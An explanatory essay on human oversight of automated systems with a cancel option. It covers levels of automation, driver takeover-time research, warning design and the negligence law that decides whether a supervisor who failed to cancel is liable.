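# Human oversight of automated decisions: is a person who can cancel a machine's action legally responsible for the outcome?

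## What it means for a person to be able to cancel a machine's action

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person watches what the system does, judges its decisions and can step in. This is roughly the definition in *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor. In many systems, the person can only cancel an action that the system has selected and would otherwise carry out by itself.

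Suppose a program runs the gates of a dam. When it calculates that the reservoir is too full, it notifies the duty engineer on her screen that a gate will open in two minutes, then opens it unless she presses a cancel key. One afternoon she does not press the key, and the water sweeps away two people fishing downstream. She did not choose to open the gate, but she could have kept it shut. Is she legally responsible for their deaths, and would the answer change if she had been given only two seconds to cancel?

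The engineer is the system's supervisor, the person who watches it and can stop or cancel what it does. In other cases the supervisor is a driver, a member of a missile crew, an official with a queue of benefit cases or the user of an AI agent. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Blame is a moral judgement that someone behaved badly. Causal contribution is how much difference the person's act or silence in fact made to what happened. One of these can be present without another. If the notice appeared after the key had stopped working, the engineer's silence then made no difference to the outcome, but the newspapers might still blame her.

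### The ladder of automation

Engineers were sorting such arrangements into types by the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely, with a computer doing part of the job. Nobody could yet build a robot to do such work alone, so they set out a scale of ways to share it. At the lowest level, a person did everything up to handing the computer a finished decision to carry out. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they devised the scale because people then tended to think a system was either automated or not.

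Most writers now cite the shorter list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The table below gives their list, with a last column inferred from it.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
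| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | The action goes ahead |
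| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

The dam program sits at level 6, the only level in the upper half of the ladder at which the person can still prevent the action. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) found that the computer at this level in the 1978 table informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The list of 2000 instead allows "a restricted time to veto". A two-second notice would satisfy the 2000 wording but plainly not the 1978 wording. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the 1978 table broke each level down into small functions, such as requesting options, approving an action and starting it, but had no function for stopping, although level 6 makes little sense without one.

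So a system can be at level 6 and still give its supervisor almost no chance to change the outcome. That chance depends on the cancel window, which is the time between the first moment a supervisor could know of a coming action or hazard and the last moment at which cancelling would still change the outcome. This window may differ from the countdown on the screen. If the engineer could see the reservoir rising an hour before the countdown began, her window opened then. If the gate cannot reverse once its motors engage, and they engage thirty seconds before the gate visibly moves, the window closes sooner than the display indicates. Her response time, the time she takes to notice, understand, decide and act, has to fit inside the window.

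*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) still uses the ladder to classify data-analysis software, but the ladder has drawn considerable criticism. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table described "a single elemental decisive step", whereas later writers applied it to whole teams of people and machines. They also doubt that a higher number always means a more powerful machine. A computer that only filters the options has great influence over someone who has no other way of learning what the options were, including a supervisor who knows only what she reads in the on-screen notice.

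Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objected in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the ladder has only one dimension, so every step towards automation looks like a step away from human control. He wanted designers to aim for high levels of both. This seems right for cancel keys. A dam program that gives an hour's notice, displays its forecast and can quickly shut the gate again is as automated as one that gives two seconds' warning, but it leaves the engineer far more control.

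### What silence does

Up to level 5 in the table, nothing happens without the person. A level 5 system has an approval design, which means it acts only after a person says yes. A level 6 system has a cancel design, which means it acts unless the supervisor stops it, so silence lets the action happen. If the engineer dozes off under a cancel design, the gate opens and the riverbank floods. Under an approval design, the gate stays shut and the reservoir may overtop the dam.

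Neither default is safe in itself, and sometimes there is a strong case for letting the machine act when the person does not respond. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) gives the example of aircraft that are about to fly into the ground. Older equipment only warned the pilot, but newer equipment takes control if the pilot does not act. This matters because a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot approve anything. The paper puts this equipment at level 7, though a pilot who first gets a warning and a moment to respond is in something close to level 6.

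A design with a time limit may still be an approval design rather than a cancel design. The 2025 review describes software that groups documents by topic, proposes merging or splitting a group, and gives the user some time to accept or decline. The change starts when the user clicks "accept", so this is an approval design.

The two designs also leave different evidence. If a person must approve an action, the system can record who approved it and when. In a cancel design, an investigator who finds no cancellation in the log cannot tell whether the person agreed, wasn't paying attention, was absent or never saw the notice. But *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval step provides no oversight at all when people approve as a matter of routine.

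Designers avoid asking for approval each time because AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) take so many actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible, and recommends approval checkpoints for some actions and monitoring or batch review for others. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one common pattern, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation, and then halts and asks. A person's silence can therefore permit some actions and block others within the same product. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the exchange is "notification rather than control", according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

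Writers on oversight usually describe a person's role by its relation to a loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines a person in the loop as taking an active part in the system's operation, a person on the loop as supervising and intervening only when necessary, and a person out of the loop as not intervening directly. Baum and Laux, whose account the 2026 study of interface design follows, consider the first two roles different in kind, because the system produces nothing without the person in the loop, while the person on the loop is outside the normal chain of events and can prevent or override its result. On that reading, an approval design puts a person in the loop and a cancel design puts a person on the loop.

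The phrase "human in the loop" is often used more loosely than this. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop, including many people whom others would describe as "on the loop". The confusion is partly historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human had to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human had to authorise an attack, and to machine learning, where the human supplied feedback for training. A company can truthfully advertise a human in the loop without disclosing what its system does when that human doesn't respond.

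### How much the person can change

The effect of silence is one thing to ask about a system. Another is how far the supervisor's answer can alter the result. Chiodo and colleagues separate three arrangements on this basis, using a car's route planner as their example:

- *Trivial monitoring.* The planner presents one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it. The person can let the machine finish or halt it, but cannot otherwise affect what it produces.
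- *Endpoint action.* The planner presents several routes and the driver picks one. The machine does its work, asks once, and the answer is the outcome.
- *Involved interaction.* Driver and planner go back and forth over where to travel, when, and with how many stops, and each answer shapes the machine's next step.

Chiodo and colleagues use "trivial" to describe the person's part in the computation, and they call the power to halt a crucial safety role. Their monitoring category covers accepting or rejecting a machine's output as well as stopping the machine mid-run, so it includes both approval and cancel designs. The dam engineer is a trivial monitor whether the gate opens only if she approves or opens unless she cancels. In both cases, she cannot tell the program to open gate 5 halfway instead.

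The boundary between the other two arrangements can blur. A planner that asks twenty yes-or-no questions looks like a conversation, yet in principle it could offer a single list of every combination of answers, about a million entries, and ask once. No driver could use such a list. What a person can manage in practice matters alongside the formal structure, and so Chiodo and colleagues add a list of the ways in which these arrangements fail:

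- The machine fails: it meets unexpected inputs, produces wrong or biased outputs, or changes its behaviour as it adapts.
- The process fails: the person has too little power, too little time to react, a late notification, poor support or an unrealistic job.
- The interface fails: outputs are incomplete or incomprehensible, the display is badly designed, or the person lacks training.
- The person fails, through fatigue, stress, overload, lack of courage, intentions at odds with the task, or automation bias, which is a tendency to trust the machine's output too readily.
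- Outside circumstances get in the way, such as unreasonable laws, social expectations or workplace demands.

Only the fourth group of failures is the supervisor's responsibility, and even fatigue may result from a rota that somebody else drew up. Chiodo and colleagues expect trivial monitoring to be especially prone to these human failures because the role is so passive, and they warn that it can also hide that the person never had enough power to intervene. They associate short reaction times and late notifications with endpoint action, though a supervisor who has only a veto can run out of time just as easily. In involved interaction, they worry more about unclear roles and fatigue that builds up over many exchanges. They based the list on ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which they then compared with the research literature. It works as a checklist but does not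 measure how often each failure happens under each arrangement.

Repeated exchanges between a person and a machine reveal more of how the machine reached its result, but they make it harder to isolate what the person contributed. When the person only monitors the machine, it is easy to say that she did not press the key to cancel its action, which may help explain why people so readily hold her responsible.

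### Why organisations add a cancel button

A veto can fail in many ways, so its popularity needs explaining. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that a human in the loop may play, and note that one person often fills several at once.

The most obvious role for a person is correction. People may catch plain errors, adjust a sound general rule to an unusual case (the engineer may know about a fishing contest that afternoon), or counter bias. MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud, is a cautionary example. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and, when no reply came, charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 per cent of its fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer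 took part. The reviewers seem to have helped, though the two sets of cases may have differed, and 44 per cent is still a high error rate. A cancel button is of limited use for correction because it removes a bad action without supplying a better one. It is better suited to resilience, where a person acts as a backstop when the automation breaks down.

Other human roles fit a cancel design poorly. A person may be there to give reasons for a decision, or to spare the people affected the indignity of being objects of a calculation, but a supervisor who stayed silent may have no reasons to give. A person may also be there to slow a process that would otherwise run too fast. Requiring approval does this, but a cancel design waits only as long as its countdown. Preserving someone's job and helping users deal with the system have little to do with a veto.

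A person may fill the remaining two roles without ever pressing the button. In what Crootof and colleagues call the stand-in role, the human's presence shows that something has been done about the risks of automation, and they suspect that many humans in the loop serve mainly this purpose. In the accountability role, the human is there to answer for the result. They borrow two terms for people who are held accountable unfairly. A "liability sponge", from Elish and Hwang, is a person who bears legal and moral responsibility despite having had no real ability to affect the outcome. A "moral crumple zone", Elish's term, is a person who takes the blame in a way that protects the system and the more distant people who designed, bought or deployed it. The European Union paper likewise warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

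These purposes can conflict. An organisation that wants its supervisor to catch errors has to pay for training, good displays and early warnings, but it needs only to put someone on the rota if it wants somebody to answer for the errors. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human may legitimately bear responsibility, provided that she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A cancel key gives her the power while the cancel window is open, but it doesn't supply the other three.

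## How long a supervisor needs to notice, decide and cancel

Whether the dam engineer had enough time to cancel is partly a matter of arithmetic. Several things have to happen in order before a cancellation can prevent harm:

1. The machine detects a hazard or selects an action.
2. It issues a warning.
3. The supervisor notices the warning.
4. She works out what is happening.
5. She decides whether to cancel.
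6. She presses the key, brakes or steers.
7. The machine stops.

Steps 3 to 6 make up her response time, R. Let L be the warning lead time, which runs from the warning to the harm, and let S be the time the machine takes to stop. Her veto is useful only if

L > R + S

If the warning is the supervisor's first clue, the time she has to cancel is L − S. With two minutes' notice and motors that cannot reverse during the last thirty seconds, she has ninety seconds. With two seconds' notice and the same motors, L is smaller than S, so even an instant response would fail. A slow detector also leaves her less time, because every second the machine spends on step 1 reduces L by a second.

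Engineers use the same comparison for cars. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) adds up the time a driver needs to react, take hold of the controls and steady the car, then compares the total with the time left. The time left is the distance to the hazard minus a safe distance, divided by the speed. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 210 metres from an obstacle, and the safe distance is 60 metres, the driver has (210 − 60) ÷ 30 = 5 seconds. If the driver needs six, the paper's system strengthens the warning and starts to brake or steer by itself.

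Real cars can fall far short of this. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), one car's takeover warning came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and another's came 0.47 seconds before. In his thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Alexander Eriksson reports that drivers take about one second to respond to sudden braking ahead, and he considers them unlikely to manage anything that demands a faster response. The warnings were therefore nearly useless, though a driver who was watching the road might have seen the car drifting earlier and had more time to cancel.

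### The spread of response times

Most measurements of R come from driving. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. She then receives a transition demand, a signal to take over within a set time, and the researchers measure how long she takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

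A 2.72-second window would be too short for some drivers, because many respond fairly quickly but some take much longer. Suppose ten drivers take 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 4.0 and 6.3 seconds. Their mean is 2.72 seconds, but a window of that length would be too short for three of them, and a window twice as long would still be too short for the slowest. A cancel design is therefore better judged by what share of supervisors would have finished in time, and on what share of occasions.

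Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which shows what makes people slower or faster:

- Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average.
- Having closed eyes beforehand added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this.
- A sound saved 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual signal, again in few studies.
- Drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over.
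- Drivers with a longer deadline took 1.35 seconds more than drivers with a shorter one.

The last result makes it harder to use these numbers as evidence of what a person could have done, because people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied this unhurried kind of transition in 26 drivers, who either monitored the system or read a newspaper until prompted to take over. Those reading the newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. The times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's summary, *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Stanton advised designing for the whole range, since designing for the mean or median would rush many drivers. But nobody had hurried the driver who took 25.7 seconds, so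 we can't conclude from that figure that the driver was incapable of responding in ten.

Fractions of a second matter when a supervisor has only seconds to act. In *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction*, Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) had 38 people supervise a simulated car that steered itself behind another vehicle. In the critical trials, the vehicle ahead braked just as the alert to take over sounded, leaving either three or five seconds to collision. There were 29 crashes in 294 trials, all with the three-second deadline. Drivers who crashed had started braking after 1.71 seconds on average, compared with 1.24 seconds in the other trials, some of which had the five-second deadline. Those who crashed had typically started braking with more than a second left, but that was too little time for the brakes to work (the S in the inequality).

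Supervisors may take longer to respond in practice than in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues' averages leave out people who never responded, and crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Participants also know that something will happen. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got a prompt every 30 to 45 seconds, whereas a driver on a real motorway may go weeks without one. On the other hand, people may respond less urgently in a simulator than on the road, because nobody can be hurt.

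Eriksson's thesis reports a correlation of 0.97 between times in the Southampton simulator and times in a Tesla on the road. This suggests that the same things slow people down in both places, but it doesn't show that the times are equal. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), found that times in real cars can differ substantially from simulator times. It mentions a set of 1,143 takeovers in which the mean time ranged from 0.83 seconds for one manufacturer to 3.10 seconds for another.

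### Touching a control and understanding the road

It is easy to measure when a driver puts a hand back on the wheel, but she does this well before she knows what is around her. For *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017) put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. Some drove manually, some monitored the automation, and the rest read articles or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove. The table shows how long it took 90 per cent of highly distracted drivers to reach each stage after the transition demand.

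| Stage | Time for 90 per cent of drivers |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Many drivers evidently took control before they had checked their speed or what was behind them. Some road rules allow ten seconds after a transition demand, which would be enough for most of these drivers to complete the first three stages but not the last.

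A driver who has looked in the mirror still needs time to understand the traffic. "Situation awareness" is the usual name for this grasp of what is nearby, what it is doing and what will happen next. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan and judge their relative speeds. Their placement of the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (2021) cites estimates from other experiments that people need about 8 seconds to become aware of hidden hazards and about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over.

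In a French experiment, drivers had enough time to act but perhaps not enough to understand the situation. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, had people read from a side screen for about six minutes while their simulated car followed another at 110 km/h. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, while two faster cars approached in the other lane. Of the 113 drivers analysed, 50 collided with something, most often the first of the faster cars. They had generally avoided the stationary vehicle but steered into a car they had not taken into account. Drivers who avoided a collision remembered the surrounding traffic modestly better. The most common way to avoid one was to stop or slow right down before changing lanes, which gave drivers more time to look. The researchers chose this scenario because about half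 of an earlier group had crashed in it, so the crash rate is a poor guide to ordinary roads.

A driver can be closer to a crash just after taking over than just before. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from assistance systems on real roads, and closely examined 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The gap was already closing and would presumably have kept closing for a while anyway, so these figures don't show that taking over was a mistake. But a log entry reading "driver in control"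 marks only the beginning of the recovery, and an investigator who treats the driver as able to prevent a crash from the instant she touches the brake is assuming that ability too early.

Cancelling is often simpler than driving. The dam engineer only has to press a key and has no lane to hold afterwards, so she may need very little time to act. But she still has to work out whether cancelling is right, because pressing the key by reflex could be the worse choice if the reservoir is about to overtop the dam.

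### Attention during a long, quiet watch

So far we have considered a supervisor who responds as soon as she gets a signal. Her task is harder when she has to spot the problem herself after hours without one. Psychologists have studied three ways in which her attention suffers.

Vigilance decline means that people detect fewer signals the longer they keep a monotonous watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, demonstrated it in the 1940s, amid concern that radar operators were missing signals. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour, although the task had not become harder and they were trying to do it well.

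Automation complacency is the decline in a supervisor's attention when a system has worked well for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it in 1993 with volunteers who steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught most of the failures. The volunteers seem to have moved their attention to where it appeared to be needed, which is fairly sensible until the system fails, so "complacency" is a somewhat unfair word for it.

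The out-of-the-loop problem is a loss of understanding that comes from watching decisions instead of making them. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of a computer program, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions to full automation understood the situation less well and were slower to decide after the failure. They had seen the relevant information but had no reason to use it. A supervisor who is awake and looking at the screen can therefore still need time to catch up.

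Driving studies have found similar results. Kuehn and colleagues found that drivers who had only monitored the automation, with no tablet to distract them, still reacted later than drivers who had been driving manually. Each drive lasted only about five minutes, and experiments this short reveal little about someone who has supervised the same car for a year without incident, which would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

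An employer who has one person watch a reliable system for an eight-hour shift can predict that she will sometimes miss things, though not when, and this matters in deciding who is to blame. Picking up a phone is different because she chose to do it.

### Why an earlier warning may not help

If the window is too short, an earlier warning gives the supervisor more time but also causes more false alarms, because predictions are less certain the further ahead they are made. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb may well stop, and a detector that warns twenty seconds ahead has to warn about many pedestrians who do.

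The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a car checks the road 100,000 times, and ten of those checks fall shortly before a crash that will happen unless the driver steps in. The car's hazard detector catches 99 per cent of real hazards however early it warns, but gives more false alarms the earlier it warns.

| Warning lead time | False alarms per 100 safe checks | Real warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are real |
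|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 8 seconds | 0.1 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 3 seconds | 0.01 | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

With the earliest setting, the detector is right about 99 per cent of safe checks and 99 per cent of dangerous ones, yet 99 of every 100 warnings are false. The reason is that safe checks outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to one, so a small error rate on the safe ones swamps everything else. In general, if p is the share of checks that are dangerous, h the share of dangers the machine catches and f the share of safe checks on which it wrongly warns, then

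share of warnings that are real = ph ÷ (ph + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, the answer depends mostly on how f compares with p, and improving h barely moves it.

People learn to ignore warnings that are often false. Suppose half of all drivers heed the twenty-second warning and nearly all of those finish in time. The car then avoids about five of the ten crashes. If everyone heeds the three-second warning but only half can finish, it again avoids about five. At eight seconds, perhaps nine in ten heed the warning and nine in ten of those finish, which avoids about eight. Liang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the research they reviewed. Results improve as the deadline grows beyond the time drivers need, then worsen once it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake an early demand for a false alarm.

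The experiments mostly leave out this problem. Kuehn and colleagues told their participants that the car would recognise every difficult situation correctly, and it did. A driver who has had a hundred pointless warnings in the past month will probably respond more slowly than those participants. Designers may also be tempted to delay a warning or braking command until the machine's assessment is more certain, as Uber did with a one-second delay in its test cars. This shortens L for the person who has to respond.

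### Ways to widen the window

One remedy is to measure whether the supervisor is ready. A driver-monitoring camera tracks her head and eyes, and if she is looking elsewhere, the car can warn her earlier or stop driving itself. Goodridge and colleagues found that drivers whose gaze was erratic and widely scattered during the two minutes before the transition demand were more likely to crash. Pupil size, a sign of mental effort, did little to predict crashes. This supports using gaze to predict crashes, but the estimate must be rough because there were only 29, and the study did not test whether a camera alert would have prevented any of them. Cameras can also miss a distracted driver, since a person can look straight at the road while thinking about something else.

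Liang and colleagues would have the car predict how long each driver needs to take over, then add a buffer. They used the deadlines that earlier researchers recommended to calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This seems sensible when the hazard can be identified well in advance, such as the end of a motorway, but it cannot help with an obstacle that the sensors have only just detected.

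Staged alerts give the supervisor a mild signal to get ready and a firm one later to act. Their advantage is that a false alarm at the mild stage takes little more than a glance. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (2021) cites an experiment in which lead times of 10 to 60 seconds made takeovers safer, but this supports early notice in general more than it supports two stages. The supervisor also has to notice the first signal. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a puff of peppermint three seconds before an audible demand, and people reported smelling it in only two of eight trials. The experiment had 33 usable trials in all, too few to settle much about timing.

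Two reviews found that a plain alert shortens takeover time, but their estimates differ widely. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a reduction of 64.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found a saving of 0.58 seconds, or roughly a fifth of their average time. A designer who relied on the larger figure could allow far too little time to respond. Continuous information may also help. Eriksson's thesis cites an experiment in which drivers who could see how reliable the automation was responded 1.1 seconds faster when it failed.

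A third approach is to make the machine safe when nobody responds. If the driver ignores the demand, the car slows and stops. Her silence then leads to a stop instead of a collision, so there is much less need for a fast response. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites researchers who found that drivers in some situations could hardly ever regain stable control, and who recommended stopping the car in those situations without asking the driver at all. It also mentions drivers who pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision. The case for an automatic stop looks strong where L is plainly shorter than R + S. But stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, and a car cannot stop for a hazard it has failed to detect.

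Finally, the designer can delay the action. If the dam program waits ten more minutes before opening a gate, the engineer gets ten more minutes to respond. This requires neither a better detector nor a faster engineer, but the water keeps rising in the meantime. Delay works only for actions that can wait. Avoiding an obstacle on the road can't, so the driving experiments support delay only indirectly, by showing that people generally take over better when they have more time. Delay also helps little if the engineer doesn't know that the countdown has begun. The program would still have to get her attention, though it could use the extra minutes to sound a second alarm or call someone else.

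## What the law asks of a person who failed to cancel

Someone injured by a machine's action that a supervisor did not cancel can sue her for negligence, the branch of civil law that deals with careless harm. The claim succeeds only if she had a duty to act, fell short of it, and would have prevented the harm by acting. Even then, the court may have to decide how much of the fault lies with others, such as her employer or the machine's maker. Most of the rules below come from England and the United States, with some from Germany, France and Spain.

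### When silence breaks a duty

English and American courts do not normally hold people liable for failing to help. If a passer-by sees a robot rolling towards someone and ignores the emergency-stop button on the wall, the injured person generally can't sue the passer-by. *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (Leggatt and Burrows, 2024), a UK Supreme Court judgment, distinguishes making matters worse from failing to protect someone from harm. Police officers had dealt with a crash on an icy road and left, and a second driver then lost control on the ice and killed Malcolm Tindall. The court threw out his widow's claim because the officers had failed to protect him but had not made the road more dangerous.

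One reason for the rule is that almost everybody could have prevented some harm somewhere, so a general duty to help would make it hard to decide whom to sue and how much help was enough. France, Germany and Spain do make it a crime to abandon someone in serious danger, but broadly only if the accused could have helped safely.

Having the power to prevent harm does not create a duty either. Deka Chambers' *The Line of Duty* (2023) makes this point about the police, who have many powers to protect people but do not owe each of them a duty of care as a result. A cancel key is also a power. By the same reasoning, the supervisor needs some further tie to the person in danger, and Pruden (2024), in *Supreme Court clarifies public authority liability*, quotes a list of four from the legal scholars Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel. Applied to a supervisor, they are:

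- She has assumed responsibility for protecting the person, perhaps by taking a job that consists of watching the machine.
- She has prevented someone else from protecting the person, perhaps by telling a guard that he can go home.
- She has a special level of control over the source of the danger, perhaps because only her key stops the machine.
- Her status creates an obligation to protect the person.

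Most paid supervisors would probably fall under the first of these and many under the third. An employment contract is a promise to the employer, so it doesn't automatically give a stranger the right to sue, but it is good evidence of what the supervisor took on. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, reported in 1969, a hospital had sent a poisoned night watchman home without treating him. The judge held that the hospital owed him proper care because its casualty department was open, and would have owed him nothing if the department had been closed. A company that staffs a monitoring desk may likewise take on a duty that it would not have had without the desk. It can't escape responsibility by closing the desk, though, because it put the robot there.

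Sometimes the person who fails to stop a machine also started it, so "failing to act" is the wrong description. For example, a driver might switch on a car's automation and then watch it hit someone instead of braking. Courts don't need to find a special relationship in that case, because she helped create the danger.

Criminal law starts from a similar rule. In *State v. Utter*, a 1971 Washington decision included in Open Casebook's *Actus Reus*, the court adopted a definition under which a criminal act can be "the omission of a possible and legally-required performance". A supervisor's failure to cancel would not meet this definition if the supervisor had a duty to cancel but no time to do it, because cancelling would have been legally required but not possible.

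### What a careful supervisor would have done

A supervisor breaks her duty if she takes less care than a reasonable person would have taken in her position. American courts sometimes test this with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a barrier round a robot would cost €1,500 a year, and without it there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of an injury costing €2 million. The expected loss is €4,000 a year, so a company that does without the barrier is negligent. For a supervisor, putting away her phone costs almost nothing, and the formula will nearly always count against her if she doesn't.

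The formula is less useful when no amount of effort would have been enough. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a doctor who has to check a tumour-detecting program that picks up patterns no human eye can see. The burden of checking it properly "approaches infinity", so under the formula the doctor is not negligent. Htin also worries that courts will rely on hindsight and infer from the accident that somebody must have been careless.

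German courts reach a similar result by asking whether a precaution was possible and reasonable. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) connects this test to the maxim that no one has to do more than they can, which most legal systems seem to accept.

The sudden-emergency rule helps a supervisor who had little time and chose badly. If she faced an unexpected danger, the court compares her with a reasonable person who had the same few seconds, not with one who had time to think it over. She may have acted reasonably even if she reversed the robot when stopping it would have been better. The rule doesn't protect someone whose own carelessness created the emergency. The danger must also have been unexpected, and an employer could argue that expecting emergencies is a supervisor's job. That argument seems fair for a hazard she has practised handling, but much less so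 for one that the machine shows her only at the last second.

Courts apply similar reasoning to people who lose control of their bodies. In *Wallace v. Johnson* (1971), the North Carolina Court of Appeals stated the general rule that a driver who suddenly faints is not negligent if the faint was unforeseeable, though the driver has to show that the faint caused the crash.

### Whether cancelling would have prevented the harm

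Factual causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the person's act or failure to act. *Barnett* is the standard English example for omissions. According to Wiss-Carline (2026), in *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital [1968] 2 WLR 422*, three night watchmen went to the hospital vomiting after they drank tea laced with arsenic. The casualty officer refused to examine them and sent them home, where Barnett died. The hospital had been careless, but his widow lost because doctors could not have given him the antidote soon enough to save him.

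A supervisor who was asleep at her desk may still not be liable if she could not have stopped the machine while awake, because civil compensation is payment for harm that a person caused. Her employer can still sack her for sleeping.

In the many cases less certain than *Barnett*, English courts ask what would probably have happened. The Law Gazette puts the threshold at 51 per cent in claims against doctors, so a patient who lost a smaller chance of recovery gets nothing. Suppose a supervisor's inattention removed a 40 per cent chance of preventing a €100,000 injury. Under the English approach she would owe nothing, but had the chance been 60 per cent she would owe the full €100,000. A French court could instead treat the lost chance as a harm in itself and award about €40,000 for the 40 per cent chance.

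If a supervisor was absent, there is also the question of what she would have done if present. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a two-year-old boy who was having trouble breathing suffered severe brain damage after a doctor did not come to him. A breathing tube would have prevented the damage, but the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The House of Lords accepted that the court should also ask whether leaving the tube out would itself have been negligent. It decided that this would not have been negligent, and the boy's claim failed.

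In a cancel design, a supervisor who missed a warning might argue that she would have dismissed it as a false alarm anyway. That defence could succeed if careful supervisors rightly dismiss most such warnings. But a court would have reason to be sceptical, since she is describing a decision she never made and has a lot to gain from being believed. Records of how she and her colleagues responded to earlier warnings would be better evidence.

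### Helpless through an earlier fault

On 14 March 1955, Emil Decina was driving alone through Buffalo, New York, when he had an epileptic seizure. His car mounted the pavement and killed four children. He could not have steered or braked during the seizure, but he had lost consciousness in four or five others the year before. New York's highest court held 4–3 that prosecutors could charge him with criminal negligence. The majority said he "deliberately took a chance" by choosing to drive. They compared him to a man who drinks hoping it will not affect his driving, and contrasted him with someone who has a heart attack without warning.

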